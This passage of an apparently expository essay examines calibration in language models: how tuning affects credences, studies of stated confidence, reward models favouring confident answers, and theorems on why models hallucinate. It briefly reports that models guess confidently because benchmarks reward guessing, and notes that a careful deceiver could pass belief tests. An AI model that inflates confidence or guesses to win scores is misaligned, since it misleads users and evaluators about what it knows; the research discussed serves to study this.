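We can therefore distinguish losing knowledge from losing access to it. If reward training changes only how the model turns its internal representation into words, the model retains its knowledge, but people can no longer read it from the logprobs. If the representation itself scores worse under a proper scoring rule after training, the model has lost knowledge. Researchers could find out which has happened by probing the same model before and after tuning. A change in the representation is not in itself a fault, since Herrmann and Levinstein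 do not require beliefs to stay stable while training is still altering the weights.

Tuned models seem to retain something like credences. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) probed 12 such models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, medical indications and word definitions. The probe estimated how likely the model was to treat each statement as true, false or neither. The researchers then probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P" and calculated how far the probabilities for x, P and the conditional would have to move to be coherent. Exact coherence was uncommon, but the median adjustment was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. This shows that the models' activations carry enough information for a probe to construct nearly coherent credences. It doesn't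 show that the models' own credences are calibrated, because Dies and colleagues calibrated the probes.

Dies and colleagues also found that a credence doesn't capture how stable a belief is. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They took the other statements that the model doesn't reject, and measured a belief's stability as the share of them that the model could accept as true without giving up the belief. The probability of a belief typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities did. Calibrated token probabilities wouldn't show users which of these beliefs are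 more likely to shift.

### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists don't think a system needs any particular internal representation to have beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), whose definition Smolin and Wilder quote, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Without further conditions, even a thermometer might count as having beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the usual remedy, due to the philosopher Daniel Dennett: attributing beliefs to the system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

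Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, likewise want to ground interpretation in behaviour, because they consider the methods for looking inside models too fragile. The probes that failed on negated sentences illustrate this fragility. But behaviour can be hard to interpret too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model that only converses has no clear line between acting and speaking. If it asserts one thing and later the opposite, it is unclear which assertion shows what it believes, and its goals are just as uncertain.

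For an interpretationist, a tuned model's token probability describes how likely the model is to take one action. A model that always answers "A" could have any credence in A above one half. To narrow down that credence, an interpretationist has to look at the model's other behavior, such as whether it hedges or which bets it accepts.

Suppose a tuned model's other choices fit a credence of 0.70. Then it is still 70% sure, whatever probability it gives to the token "A", and it has lost no knowledge through tuning. The logprobs alone no longer reveal that credence, but people can still find it by asking further questions. If the model instead bets as though it were 99% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time, its credence has become less accurate and it has lost knowledge.

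It is also possible that no credence fits a model's reports and choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can't report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act when the same decision was framed as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. The interpretationist can tolerate some inconsistency in models, as in people. But where a model's choices show no pattern at all, it has no definite belief that tuning could damage or conceal.

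If we count a base model's whole output distribution as its action, we can best predict it by treating the model as a forecaster that wants a low log loss on the next token. Its token probabilities are then degrees of belief about text. After reward training, the model is better described as an agent choosing its answers, so the drop in calibration between OpenAI's two graphs is not by itself a reason to think that a belief has changed.

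It may be unclear whose belief is in question. Smolin and Wilder describe a disagreement over whether beliefs belong to the model as a whole, to a persona it adopts, or to a single conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times and report a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically about half of the variation in the reported probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. An auditor who asks what "the model" believed may therefore get a different answer from each conversation when the model reasons before it answers.

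## Whether a tuned model's stated confidence fills the gap

If a tuned model's token probabilities reflect how it selects what to say, users lose little as long as the model can state its confidence. Both Christiano's argument and Wagner and Abend's recommendation rely on this. The stated number has to match how often the model is right. It should also reflect all the information the model has about whether its answer is right, because otherwise someone with access to the token probabilities would still know more than someone who asked the model.

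### Asking for a percentage

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five tuned models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and all 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Many companies didn't release token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's own probability. They compared this with the percentage the model stated when they asked for an answer and the chance that it was right. In another version, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each and kept the likeliest. These are GPT-4's calibration errors:

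| Source of the probability | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Across five models and three sets of questions, the stated percentage had the lower error in 12 of 15 comparisons when the model made one guess, and in 14 of 15 when it made four. The idea of asking for several guesses comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Letting the model reason step by step before it gave a percentage did not improve calibration.

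The study supports the reply but doesn't test Christiano's own guess that a tuned model's stated probability would be worse than the base model's token probabilities. Tian and colleagues compared stated probabilities with the tuned model's own samples. They sampled the Claude models with top-p set to 0.7, which may have made Claude's sampled shares look more overconfident than its full distribution was. They used no such cut-off for the GPT models, so it can't explain the figures in the table.

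### Ranking and calibration

Calibration alone doesn't show which answers are right, so researchers also measure ranking, which is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as half.

Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and gets 45 right, then answers 50 hard ones and gets 25 right. Here are three ways it could state its confidence:

| Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | Calibration error | Ranking score | Brier score |
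|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0 points | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 29 points | 0.74 | 0.29 |

A model that always says 70% is calibrated but ranks no better than chance. A model that says 99.9% and 99% ranks its answers as well as a model that says 90% and 50%, because ranking depends only on the order of the numbers. The Brier score reflects both properties. If a share $w_g$ of the answers gets confidence $p_g$, and a fraction $a_g$ of those answers is right, then

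$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g w_g (p_g - a_g)^2 + \sum_g w_g\, a_g (1 - a_g).$$

The sum of squared gaps is zero when the model is calibrated. The other sum shrinks as the model better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

An editor who can check only ten claims needs good ranking, while a doctor weighing a drug's side effects against the chance that a diagnosis is right needs the actual probability. With enough questions with known answers, someone could learn to read a model's 99.9% as 90% and its 99% as 50%. But no such translation would help with the model that always says 70%, since it gives the easy and hard questions the same number.

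On trivia, having Llama 2 state a percentage with four guesses reduced its calibration error from 0.151 to 0.069, but the stated percentages were worse at sorting its right answers from its wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured sorting by discarding the least confident answers and calculating the accuracy of the rest, averaged over every possible cut-off. This score fell from 0.865 to 0.816. Some of the drop may reflect different answers rather than worse sorting, because the score also depends on how many answers are right. GPT-4 showed no such loss on trivia, and its score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.462 to 0.619.

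### What reward models prefer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reward models used in tuning favour confident answers. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, which has a better and a worse response for each prompt, and added confidence scores at random, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

When two answers were identical except for the confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high score, even if the answer was the worse response from the original pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, the reward models ranked the worse response first much more often than they did without the scores.

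The researchers also compared open models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, the models' stated confidence was spread fairly widely before this training and concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards.

They also trained Llama 3 8B themselves, against a reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method of reinforcement learning. But this training reduced the error of the model's stated confidence on four of six tests when it answered ordinary prompts without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the error fell from 0.208 to 0.173, while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. The gain in accuracy could account for the smaller error, so this result doesn't show that the model learned to judge its answers.

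Those ordinary prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had little opportunity to favour high ones. In another run, Leng and colleagues added a request for one to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. This raised the error from 0.173 to 0.222 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.425 to 0.548 on TruthfulQA. The ranking score on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.58 to 0.51, so stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral 7B, the other model they trained.

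Training a model to state its confidence can make its stated confidence less informative if the reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training that scores confidence against correctness can make it easier for the model to express a signal already present after pretraining.

### Newer models

The models in those studies are old. More recently, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking them to give each answer a probability from 0 to 100. The questions covered physical scenes, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times.

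A guesser who picks one of the four options at random and always claims 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

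Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so its Brier score would have been 0.143 if it had always stated 82.7% confidence. Its actual score, one of the best, was lower, which means that its stated confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The better models still had biases. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the supposedly unknowable ones, strong models often stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

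So some tuned models can give useful percentages without special training by the user, but users can't assume that every recent model can. The companies have released stronger models since this test, and 50 questions of each kind are too few to show how well even the tested models' stated confidence matches their accuracy in general.

Confidence expressed in words during long reasoning is harder to judge. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied seven models, including ones trained to reason at length and similar ones without that training. They scored how decisively the model worded each reasoning step, then compared the score with three estimates of the model's confidence in that step. The first estimate used the model's internal activations and token probabilities, the second used token probabilities alone, and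 the third measured how consistently the model produced the same step when resampled.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, correctly answered 87% of olympiad mathematics problems and 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. The average decisiveness of its wording fell much less, from 0.75 to 0.55. The comparison is imperfect because a confident step can be correct even when the final answer is wrong. On the expert questions, the three estimates of the model's internal confidence were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, so its wording nearly matched its internal confidence by the second estimate but was far too cautious by the first.

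Gani and colleagues found that reasoning training did not by itself make wording more faithful. Prompts that had improved faithfulness in ordinary models mostly failed to help reasoning models. But the estimates of internal confidence disagree so much that it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the wording and how much from the measurement.

### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

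Yamin and colleagues avoid having to choose a measure of internal confidence. They ask whether a model makes decisions as though it held the probability it reports. To define what this means, they use the perturbed utility maximizer described earlier. In one of their medical settings, it chooses the probability $q_a$ of each action $a$ to maximize

$$\sum_a q_a U_a(p) - C(q),$$

where $p$ is its belief that the patient is ill, $U_a(p)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given that belief, and $C$ is the penalty. The penalty must be strictly convex, which ensures that there is a single best set of action probabilities.

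If $C$ is β times the KL divergence from a default policy, the solution has the same exponential form as before, with expected utility in place of reward. Suppose the agent must call a patient ill or healthy, earns one point for being right, and by default makes each call half the time. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the patient being ill. At β = 0.5, it calls the patient ill 60% of the time if $p = 0.6$ and 83% of the time if $p = 0.9$. The patient's symptoms affect the decision only through $p$.

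Researchers can test whether a model's stated probability expresses its whole belief. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of illness and then, in separate conversations, diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 30% were its whole belief, illness would be equally common among those 40 and the other 60, apart from chance. If 18 of the 40 are ill but only 12 of the other 60 are, the diagnoses contain information that the 30% leaves out. This is a test of sufficiency, which means that once we know the stated probability, knowing the diagnosis shouldn't help us predict who is ill.

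The model's action must also respond to its stated probability of illness. With only two options, the model should choose "ill" more often as that probability rises. Yamin and colleagues also let models decline to diagnose, and the frequency of declining may rise and then fall as the probability rises. They therefore score each action by how much more attractive it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average score of the chosen actions should rise with the stated probability.

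Suppose "healthy" has the value 0, declining 0.4 and "ill" 1. If a model makes these choices 70%, 20% and 10% of the time at a low stated belief, the average value is 0.18. If the shares are 30%, 40% and 30% at a higher stated belief, the average rises to 0.46, and the test requires such a rise. The researchers don't know the model's values, so a program searches for any set of values that makes the average rise from each fifth of the stated beliefs to the next, and the model fails only if no such set exists.

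Neither test assumes a particular utility function. Yamin and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical relaxation of the penalty, a model passes both exactly when some agent of this kind could hold the stated beliefs and behave as the model does. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, because a sufficiently careful deceiver could also pass.

### Results in four medical settings

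The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used real records for structural heart disease and diabetes. For fever and crying, they simulated patients using models that an expert in paediatric medicine had built. Each setting had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the statistical test for sufficiency. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained a separate program to predict illness from the stated probability, then measured how much its squared error fell when they added the model's action as an input. The table also counts the models whose actions clearly shifted with belief in the required way.

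| Setting | Average fall in error from seeing the action | Models whose actions clearly followed belief |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.3% | 3 of 4 |
| Crying | 5.2% | 4 of 4 |
| Fever | 2.1% | 2 of 4 |
| Diabetes | 7.7% | 0 of 4 |

The diabetes average is misleading because nearly all of it comes from Llama 4 Scout. Seeing the action improved predictions by about 30% for that model and by less than 1% for each of the others. Across all settings, the average improvement was 15% for Llama and between 5% and 6% for the others. Only eight of the 16 individual improvements were clearly above zero.

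Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is true on average, but not for heart disease, where seeing the action reduced the error by 22% for DeepSeek-R1 and 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, so a doctor who saw only the stated probability would have missed useful information.

The results of the other test were better. Actions clearly followed belief in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more fit a weaker rule, which allows the average to stay level but not to fall. Only the results for Llama on fever clearly violated the weaker rule. The stated probabilities were therefore generally in line with the direction of the decisions, even where they were incomplete.

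Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix the failures of sufficiency. Recalibration can turn every stated 30% into 40%, but all those patients still get the same number. If the model's decisions separate the sicker patients from the healthier ones, the recalibrated number still lacks that information.

A model can fail the test without hiding a more accurate belief. Suppose its estimate for a patient is 50%, but it sometimes writes 40% and sometimes 60%. Its decision in a separate conversation is another noisy reading of the same estimate, and two noisy readings are usually more informative than one. The default policy can also cause a failure. The penalty in the definition is the same for every patient, whereas a language model's starting distribution depends on the prompt. If a symptom makes the starting model more likely to write "ill", KL-penalized training can preserve some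 of that tendency even if the stated belief doesn't reflect it.

The stated probabilities also often contradicted one another. A model's overall probability of illness should equal the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by the probability it assigns to each group. The models usually violated this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and a model could do well on the decision tests and still do poorly on this one.

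### Sixteen readings of one belief

Smolin and Wilder build the noise into their model. They assume that every response to a case reflects one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Stated probabilities scatter around $z$, and for each kind of decision $j$ the probability $P_j$ of acting follows

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z},$$

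where $\beta_j$ is positive, so a higher belief always makes action more likely. (It is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.)

Their 16 requests were for one numerical probability, two ratings on five-step scales and 13 decisions. One decision request had no special instructions, and the others included a probability threshold, the penalties for two kinds of error, or the terms of a bet. Some of these were the same problem in different words. For example, acting when the probability exceeds one third is the best policy both when the penalty for a missed case is twice that for a false alarm and when a bet wins two points or loses one.

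The researchers fitted the formula on one set of cases, then tested it on new ones. They inferred $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the held-out responses. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and those with greater general capability made more predictable decisions. When the researchers predicted decisions in a subject and format they had not used to fit the formula, predictions remained highly accurate for the best models but got much worse for weaker ones. Weaker models still tended to act more often as $z$ rose, but they followed the stated thresholds less closely.

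In the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other responses. This is the most useful result for someone who can only ask the model questions. The percentage counts only performance above chance, a ranking score of 0.5. If the inferred belief scored 0.90 and the stated probability scored 0.87, the stated probability would provide 0.37/0.40, or about 92%, of the predictive power. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other responses.

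This is good evidence that capable models act on something close to what they report, which is what interpretationists would want to see before attributing a belief to them. It doesn't show that the report is calibrated, because Smolin and Wilder use the stated probability to set the scale of $z$.

They also found that capable models' decisions typically contained little information about the truth beyond what the inferred belief already captured. That fits the idea that noise in the stated number caused many of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. However, the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

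### When token probabilities rank better

In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) found a case in which asking the model for its confidence was not enough. They gave GPT-4o 100,000 news articles about individual companies, all published after its training data ended, and had it answer "A" if the company's share price would rise that day and "B" if it would fall. They sorted the predictions into fifths by how far the token probability of "A" was from 50%. Predictions were right about 51% of the time in the least confident fifth and 64.7% of the time in the most confident.

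These probabilities were badly calibrated. They clustered near 0 and 1, and in versions of the prompt that mentioned analysts' opinions, the chosen letter's probability averaged about 98%. Even the most confident fifth of the predictions were correct far less often than that. But sharpening can distort probabilities without changing their order, as it did in the earlier example of reward training at β = 0.1.

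To compare token probabilities with stated confidence, Chen and colleagues simulated trading on overnight news. GPT-4o chose "A" for good news or "B" for bad news, then wrote a confidence score between 0 and 1. The simulated fund bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures average return relative to the variability of returns, depended on which articles it used:

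| Articles used | Average yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High confidence by token probability | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |

Using token probabilities produced a statistically significant gain. The lower Sharpe ratio with stated confidence was not statistically significant (t = −1.28), although the paper's introduction describes it as significant. Stated confidence therefore did not help, but the evidence that it did harm is weak. The returns exclude trading costs, which would be high for a fund that trades every day.

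GPT-4o's stated scores were too coarse for this task. The model wrote exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases and rarely used more than one decimal place. The token probabilities could distinguish 99% from 99.9%, and such small differences helped sort the predictions. The two measures still ranked articles fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

The stated confidence also depended on which answer GPT-4o happened to give. Chen and colleagues took 500 articles for which the probability of "A" was between 40% and 60% and ran the model about 100 times on each. For the same article, stated confidence was on average 0.034 higher after an answer of "A" than after an answer of "B". Among articles for which "B" was the likelier answer, the difference was still 0.022. GPT-4o may have been biased towards the letter "A", or it may have given higher confidence scores for good news.

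This result comes from one older model that had to write its score immediately after a single letter, without reasoning. It also concerns share prices, which are so hard to predict that even slightly better sorting is valuable. Smolin and Wilder asked how well a stated probability predicts a model's other responses, not how well it predicts the market. A rounded score can predict most of a model's decisions and still miss the small differences between forecasts that a trader needs.

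## Whether a calibrated speaker must say false things

The arguments so far concern what people lose when tuning damages calibration, but Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a reason to want some of that damage. They consider a model that makes each kind of statement about as often as its training text does. They prove that such a model will hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, about certain facts at a predictable rate, even if every sentence in the text is true. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations has to make the model's frequencies differ from those in the text.

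### Calibration for whole statements

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts text well should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". Sampling word by word from the same probabilities will also produce complete sentences about people's lunches, and nearly all of these will be false, because the training text doesn't include what most people ate.

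The usual test of calibration compares the probability of an answer with how often such answers are right. Kalai and Vempala instead compare how often a model generates a piece of information with how often that information appears in text. Let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model generates the information $y$, and $p(y)$ its share of naturally occurring text. The model is calibrated if, for every probability $z$,

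$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(y) \mid g(y) = z\right] = z.$$

If a calibrated model generates each of a thousand facts with a probability of one in a million, those facts must average a millionth of the text each. The definition applies to meanings because calibration on tokens guarantees very little. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly produced gibberish.

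A model that reproduced the text's distribution exactly would be calibrated and, if the text was true, would never state a falsehood. A model that chose evenly among all possible statements would also be calibrated, but nearly everything it said would be false. The theorem concerns what a model can achieve when it has to learn from a limited sample of text, from which no learner can recover the text's distribution exactly.

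### Facts that appear only once

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, all of them true. Of these, 20 million are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text, perhaps because it was printed once in an obituary. The other 80 million are about people whose birthday appears more than once, such as Einstein. People whose birthday appears only once therefore account for 20% of the statements, but a larger share of the people.

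This 20% also estimates how much the model has not seen. If we remove one birthday statement at random from the training text, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that birthday. The removed statement is much like a new one from the same source, so about 20% of new birthday statements will give a birthday that the training text lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

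About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore be about birthdays it has never seen. The share can differ slightly, because calibration constrains only the average within each group of statements to which the model assigns equal probability, and a group can mix seen and unseen statements. But possible unseen statements far outnumber seen facts, so this mixing can shift little probability. The model also has no information about which unseen statements are true. Ignoring leap years, one date in 365 is right for each person, so about 19.9% of all the model's birthday statements will be false.

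Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{false statements} \ge \text{facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,\lvert\text{facts}\rvert}{\lvert\text{possible falsehoods}\rvert} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make it calibrated. The bound works well for lunches, where the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays there are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees nothing. A later theorem by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives a much better bound for birthdays. With 100 million training examples, the share of false answers is at least 18% minus a term for miscalibration.

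The earlier bound can't be made much stronger in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that repeats a random seen fact 80% of the time and otherwise makes a random unseen statement. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its statements are false.

The result also depends on the facts being arbitrary, so that no pattern in the text helps the model guess them. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules. It also doesn't explain why models invent books and articles, since most real titles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those inventions may come from limited model capacity. They also assume that no unseen statement is especially likely to appear in new text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without this assumption, their bound rules nothing out once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per fact. For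 birthdays, that would take only a few hundred documents.

### From recognising true statements to making them

Kalai and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a more general route. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we accept every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of items misjudged in this way, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, then the share of errors in the text the model generates satisfies

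$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so we reject every date, including the right one. The test gives the wrong dates and the right date equal total weight, so its error is one half. If $\delta$ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

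The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements, $\hat p(\mathcal{A})$, and their share of the training text, $p(\mathcal{A})$. Log loss keeps this difference small. Multiply the probability of every accepted statement by $s$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The expected log loss changes by

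$$\ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(\mathcal{A})\bigr) - p(\mathcal{A}) \ln s,$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})$. If the model gives the accepted statements 95% of its probability but they make up 80% of the text, the slope is 0.15, and making $s$ slightly smaller reduces the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will tend to make it during training, so $\delta$ should end up near zero.

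This requirement is weaker than a low expected calibration error, because it involves only one threshold. It also compares the model with its training text, so it compares the model with the truth only if that text is true. Kalai and colleagues expect real training text, which contains mistakes, to produce more errors than their bounds imply.

### Breaking the match in two ways

Three hypothetical models answer questions about birthdays. Each has learned the answers to 80% of the questions, and its training text does not contain the answers to the rest. The training text also never includes "I don't know".

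| What the model does when it hasn't seen the answer | False answers | Miscalibration δ |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over all 365 dates | 19.9% | 0 |
| Always gives the same date for the same person | 19.9% | 0.20 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 |

The model that declines to answer avoids falsehoods, but it is miscalibrated because it says something the training text never says. The theorem gives us reason to want this kind of miscalibration. The model that always gives the same date is just as miscalibrated, but it is wrong as often as the calibrated model. Sharpening therefore doesn't make a model more truthful about facts it hasn't seen.

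Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's two GPT-4 graphs and suggest that the graphs fit their theory, since tuning reduced hallucination and worsened calibration. They acknowledge that the graphs measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, which differs from the kind in their theory. The GPT-4 test considered only the letters A to D, so the model could not improve its score by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions like these, and it has no calibration term. The worse calibration in the second graph is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 had learned to stop making things up.

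To decline to answer the right questions, a model has to distinguish the birthdays it knows from those it doesn't. Kalai and Vempala cite research, including work by Kadavath and colleagues, suggesting that models often can. So the useful kind of miscalibration depends on the model having good information about its own uncertainty, which is what defenders of calibration want to preserve.

### What is left after Wagner and Abend's objection

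In an appendix to *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend object that Kalai and Vempala assume calibration is appropriate for generated text. Always giving the best answer is the most accurate policy, so Wagner and Abend see no reason to want a model that varies its answers according to their chance of being right.

This objection works better against the paper's title than against its argument. Kalai and Vempala write that prediction and generation have different requirements. They warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, and they expect developers to give up some calibration to reduce it. Their theorem assumes calibration, which is plausible for base models because log loss fits them to text. The theorem is still a good explanation of why a base model makes up birthdays, and it predicts which kinds of facts models will hallucinate most.

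The theorem does not show that tuned models must say false things, because a tuned model need not make statements as often as people write them. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know".

A tuned model can also express calibrated confidence without making anything up. If someone asks for a birthday it hasn't seen, it can reply that it doesn't know and that each date has a chance of about 1 in 365. This reply is both true and calibrated. A speaker is forced to say false things only if its *statements* have to match the text.

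Wagner and Abend's alternative doesn't by itself prevent falsehoods either. A model rewarded only for accuracy will give its best guess, even if that guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The best response could be a guess or "I don't know," depending on how people score answers.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

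Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers evaluate models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

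In their view, adding a few tests for hallucination won't change this, because developers will still want high scores on the many tests that reward guessing. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, since the tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing. This argument doesn't show how much of a particular model's guessing comes from these incentives. Developers can also train models on rewards that differ from the tests they report.

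### A price for mistakes

Their remedy is to add a confidence threshold $t$ to the instructions of existing tests. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, its expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

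which is above zero exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. This is the rule that Plaut and colleagues used, written the other way round: they started from a penalty and worked out the threshold.

At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with 75% confidence has an expected gain of 0.75 points and an expected loss of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it breaks even, as it should at the threshold. The paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

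| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Some human exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used such penalties in hallucination tests, but usually without telling the model what the penalty is. Kalai and colleagues argue that an unstated penalty forces developers to guess how cautious their model should be, so no single model can be best. If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting its behaviour.

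They call this ability behavioural calibration. The model has to give the most useful answer that it is at least $t$ confident in, and otherwise decline. It doesn't have to state a probability, which can sound odd (their example is "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th"). An evaluator can check for behavioural calibration by asking the same questions at several thresholds. If a behaviourally calibrated model answers some questions at $t = 0.5$ but declines them at $t = 0.75$, between 50% and 75% of those answers should be right.

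This kind of calibration suits a policy. At each threshold, the model can put all its probability on one response, as Christiano expected a good policy to do, and the pattern across thresholds still reveals how sure it is. The scoring rewards it for getting this right. If a test draws $t$ evenly between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever $t$ is below some cutoff $r$, its average score is

$$r + (1-c)\ln(1-r).$$

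A model that is 70% sure scores 0.29 on average with a cutoff of 0.5, 0.34 with a cutoff of 0.7 and 0.21 with a cutoff of 0.9. The best cutoff is always the model's actual chance of being right, so this is a proper scoring rule. A single fixed threshold reveals much less, because the score then depends only on whether the model correctly places its chance of being right above or below that threshold.

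### How often leading models guess

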